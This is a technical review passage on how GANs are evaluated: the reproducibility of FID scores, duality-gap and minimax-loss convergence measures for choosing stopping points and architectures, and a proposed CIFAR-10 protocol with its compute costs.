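Kang, Shin and Park (2022), in *StudioGAN*, implemented 30 GANs in one software library and trained many of them from scratch. They had found that published scores often conflicted. BigGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 was 14.73 in the original paper, 7.27 in a later one and 4.16 in their own. Their version of SAGAN, an earlier GAN, scored 51.82 on ImageNet, compared with 18.28 in the original paper. They couldn't identify the exact causes, but they reported that even the order in which data move onto the GPU can noticeably change a training result.

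Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. The FID of one BigGAN trained on ImageNet ranged from 8.54 to 10.86, depending on how its normalization layers computed their statistics during image generation.

Kang and colleagues propose standard rules for resizing and saving images, and ask researchers to state the dataset split and software version and to score realism and variety separately. Their rules don't cover the number of runs, the choice of checkpoint or evidence of convergence. They average three runs on CIFAR-10 and two on subsets of ImageNet, and report a single run on the larger datasets. Their main tables don't show the spread between runs. They also restarted runs that collapsed early, so readers can't tell how often each GAN fails. The benchmark made scoring more consistent, but it did not adopt the main recommendation of Lucic and colleagues.

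In 2026, Kim and colleagues reported means and standard deviations over five runs, but they took the best checkpoint from each run. One study can't show how common either practice is.

The problem also affects methods that search for GAN architectures automatically. *Neural Architecture Search for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2025) compares 21 such methods. It describes "convergence stability" as consistent performance across different initial weights, which is closer to reproducibility than to reaching an equilibrium. It concludes that existing scores may not fully capture this stability and that the field needs better ways to assess it.

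Nine of the 21 methods use the Inception Score, FID or both to guide the search. Researchers then report the same scores for the architecture they found, so the reported scores have been used to select the architecture as well as the checkpoint. Retraining the chosen architecture from scratch removes some of the luck in that selection. Only alphaGAN uses the duality gap, although Alotaibi and Ahmed mistakenly say in one passage that alphaGAN minimizes an alpha-divergence.

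### When to stop

Researchers who keep the best checkpoint don't need to know exactly when to stop training, because they can train for too long and go back. A stopping rule would save the extra computation and determine in advance which network they report.

The main evidence that the duality gap can support such a rule comes from Grnarova and colleagues' toy data with seven clusters, where the gap rose again late in training, and from their single run on text.

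For photographs, the evidence is mostly that these measures correlate with FID during training. A high correlation doesn't show that a measure can identify the best time to stop training, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 100 | 60 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Measure | 10 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

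The correlation is 0.99 because both numbers fall steeply at the start. But FID is best at the fifth check, while the measure keeps improving until the tenth. A more useful test would compare the network chosen by the stopping rule with the best network from the same run.

### Which hyperparameters to keep

The evidence for choosing hyperparameters includes large image models. Tian, Su and colleagues (2020), in *AlphaGAN*, used the duality gap to choose the generator's architecture. Wherever the generator could use one of several operations, such as convolutions of different sizes, their search network computed all of them and added the results using adjustable weights. On CIFAR-10, the search repeated three steps:

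1. Train the generator and discriminator on half of the training images.
2. Using the other half, train opponents and estimate the duality gap.
3. Adjust the weights on the operations to lower that estimate.

The researchers then trained the resulting generator from scratch. They report the best of three runs for their method and for the baselines they reproduced.

| What guided the search | GPU-hours | FID on CIFAR-10 |
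|---|---|---|
| Random search | 40 | 15.43 |
| GAN loss (AdversarialNAS) | 24 | 10.87 |
| Duality gap, 20 steps per opponent | 3 | 10.35 |
| Duality gap, 390 steps per opponent | 22 | 11.34 |

The large improvement over random search suggests that the estimated gap was a useful guide. When Tian and colleagues trained architectures from different stages of the search, the later ones, found as the gap fell, tended to score better. The advantage over AdversarialNAS is small, and that method searched a different set of architectures. The longer opponent searches didn't produce a better generator, although a difference of one FID point could be chance with so few runs.

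Tian and colleagues also applied the method to StyleGAN2. On FFHQ, a dataset of high-resolution faces, the generator found with the duality gap had an FID of 2.75, while one of the same size found with the GAN loss had 3.47. This is better evidence that the gap is a more useful guide than the loss, because the two setups were more similar.

The improvement over StyleGAN2 itself is harder to judge. When the team trained the original architecture on FFHQ, it reached an FID of 3.50 after 20 million training images, but the published score was 2.84 after 25 million. The new generator also had 53 million parameters, compared with 30 million in the original. On CelebA, where the generators were the same size, FID improved from 2.17 to 1.94. One version of the search failed on both FFHQ and photographs of churches.

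The evidence for ordinary hyperparameters comes from smaller experiments. Sidheekh and colleagues used the perturbed gap to choose learning rates for training on points in the plane and the proximal gap to choose an update ratio on MNIST.

### Which of two models is better

The minimax loss is a better candidate than the duality gap for comparing trained generators, because the duality gap also depends on the discriminator each generator trained with and on other generators with the same architecture.

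To compare minimax losses, researchers need to use the same objective, discriminator architecture, data and search budget for every generator. The evidence from photographs is limited to four GANs that Grnarova and colleagues ranked on CIFAR-10. Their ranking matched the one given by FID.

Agreement with FID is also an imperfect test, because other sample scores can rank models differently. On an ImageNet subset with 100 easily recognized classes, Kang and colleagues found that BigGAN had a better FID than StyleGAN2 (18.64 against 22.21). When they replaced FID's Inception network with SwAV, a vision network trained without labels, StyleGAN2 scored better (3.42 against 4.41).

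Lucic and colleagues created a dataset of simple triangle images that avoids this problem. One can estimate how far a generated image is from the nearest true triangle, which gives a direct measure of precision. To measure recall, they search for noise inputs that make the generator reproduce each test image. Many of their GANs did poorly on precision, recall or both. Triangles are much simpler than photographs, but they would be a harder test for a convergence measure than points in the plane, and the correct answer is known.

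### Whether a rerun reproduced a result

Suppose a paper reports the best of ten runs, and another team repeats the experiment once, changing only the seed. All 11 runs are equally likely to be the best, so the new run has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the published score. A worse score is therefore weak evidence that either team made a mistake. Publishing all ten scores would let the second team check whether its run falls within the usual range.

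A convergence measure might help explain a result outside that range. If the duality gap is much larger than in the original runs, something probably went wrong in training. If the gap and minimax loss match but FID doesn't, the scoring is a more likely cause. Kang and colleagues scored the same BigGAN on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels using features from Swin-T, an image classifier, and got a distance of 19.15 with one resizing method and 30.36 with another. The minimax loss avoids this problem because its discriminator can work on the images at their original size.

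This use is a suggestion that these studies did not test. It would also require the first team to publish its gap estimates and all the details of its opponent searches. If that team releases the generator itself, scoring it again is a simpler check.

### A protocol that could show whether the measure helps

An experiment could test whether a convergence measure works better than simpler ways of choosing a network. The version below uses CIFAR-10, with runs of up to 100,000 updates for each network.

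- **Data:** Train the GAN on 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. Use 5,000 to train the opponents and 5,000 to compute the measure. Keep the 10,000 test images for the sample scores.
- **Opponents:** Train each opponent for 400 steps at every check, using the same procedure for all models. At the end, repeat the estimate with new opponents and 800 steps. If the ranking of the models changes, the search budget was too small.
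- **Seeds:** Train each model at least five times and report every run, including failures.
- **Stopping:** Before training, declare a rule such as checking every 5,000 updates and stopping when the minimax loss has not improved by a set margin for three checks in a row. Keep the network from the last check. Repeated estimates on one trial checkpoint can show how large the margin should be.
- **Sample scores:** Compute FID, precision and recall for that network and report them separately from the convergence measure.

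To evaluate the rule, the researchers would also let each run continue to 100,000 updates and score all the saved checkpoints afterwards. The rule works well if the networks it chose have nearly the same FID as the best ones. It should also do better than stopping every run after a fixed number of updates chosen on separate trial runs. If it doesn't, the convergence measure isn't worth computing for this purpose.

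One can estimate the compute required by counting updates and assuming that a generator update takes as much compute as a discriminator update. A full run has 200,000 updates and 20 checks.

| Measure | Extra updates | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 8,000 | 4% |
| Duality gap | 16,000 | 8% |
| Proximal gap, 20 inner steps | 176,000 | 88% |

The final estimate of the duality gap, with 800 steps, adds less than 1% to the computation. The extra seeds add much more, since five runs take five times as much computation as one. But for a team that has already tried 100 hyperparameter settings, as Lucic and colleagues did, five more runs add only 5%.

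Five seeds may still be too few. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.9, as for the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, two models need to differ by about 2.8 FID points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. R3GAN and StyleGAN2-ADA differ by 0.46 on this dataset, which five runs of each could establish only if the standard deviation were about 0.3 or less.

### The case against using convergence for evaluation

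Users want good samples, and a GAN can produce them without ever reaching an equilibrium. The well-performing GANs that Berard and colleagues examined were not at a local Nash equilibrium, and BigGAN produced its best images before it collapsed. Once someone saves a generator, it no longer matters whether further training would have changed it.

This argument is convincing for someone choosing a network to use. It is weaker for a researcher proposing a training method, because other people will have to run that method. A GAN that is good only at unpredictable points in training is less useful to them than one that is reliably good at the end. However, reporting results from several seeds at a fixed stopping time would show much of this difference without a convergence measure.

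Some requirements are also easier to check directly. Kang and colleagues tested ContraGAN, which generates images of a requested class, on an ImageNet subset of 100 classes that are hard to recognize. ContraGAN had a better FID than BigGAN (21.14 against 24.40), but a classifier recognized the requested class in only 2.6% of its images, against 23.7% for BigGAN. A user who needs images of a particular class would learn more from this classifier test than from a duality gap.

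Values from different papers may also not be comparable, because they depend on the objective, the networks and the search for an opponent. A shared benchmark could fix the objective, the opposing discriminator and the search budget, much as Kang and colleagues standardized the calculation of FID. Minimax losses would then be comparable within the benchmark, but duality gaps would still depend on which generators each architecture allows.

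Many comparisons now include models that aren't GANs. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, Kang and colleagues measured an FID (lower is better) of 2.32 for StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, and 4.01 for the diffusion model ADM-G-U, but they found the diffusion model's images more plausible. Researchers could use the minimax loss to compare the two, but it wouldn't show whether either model's training had converged.
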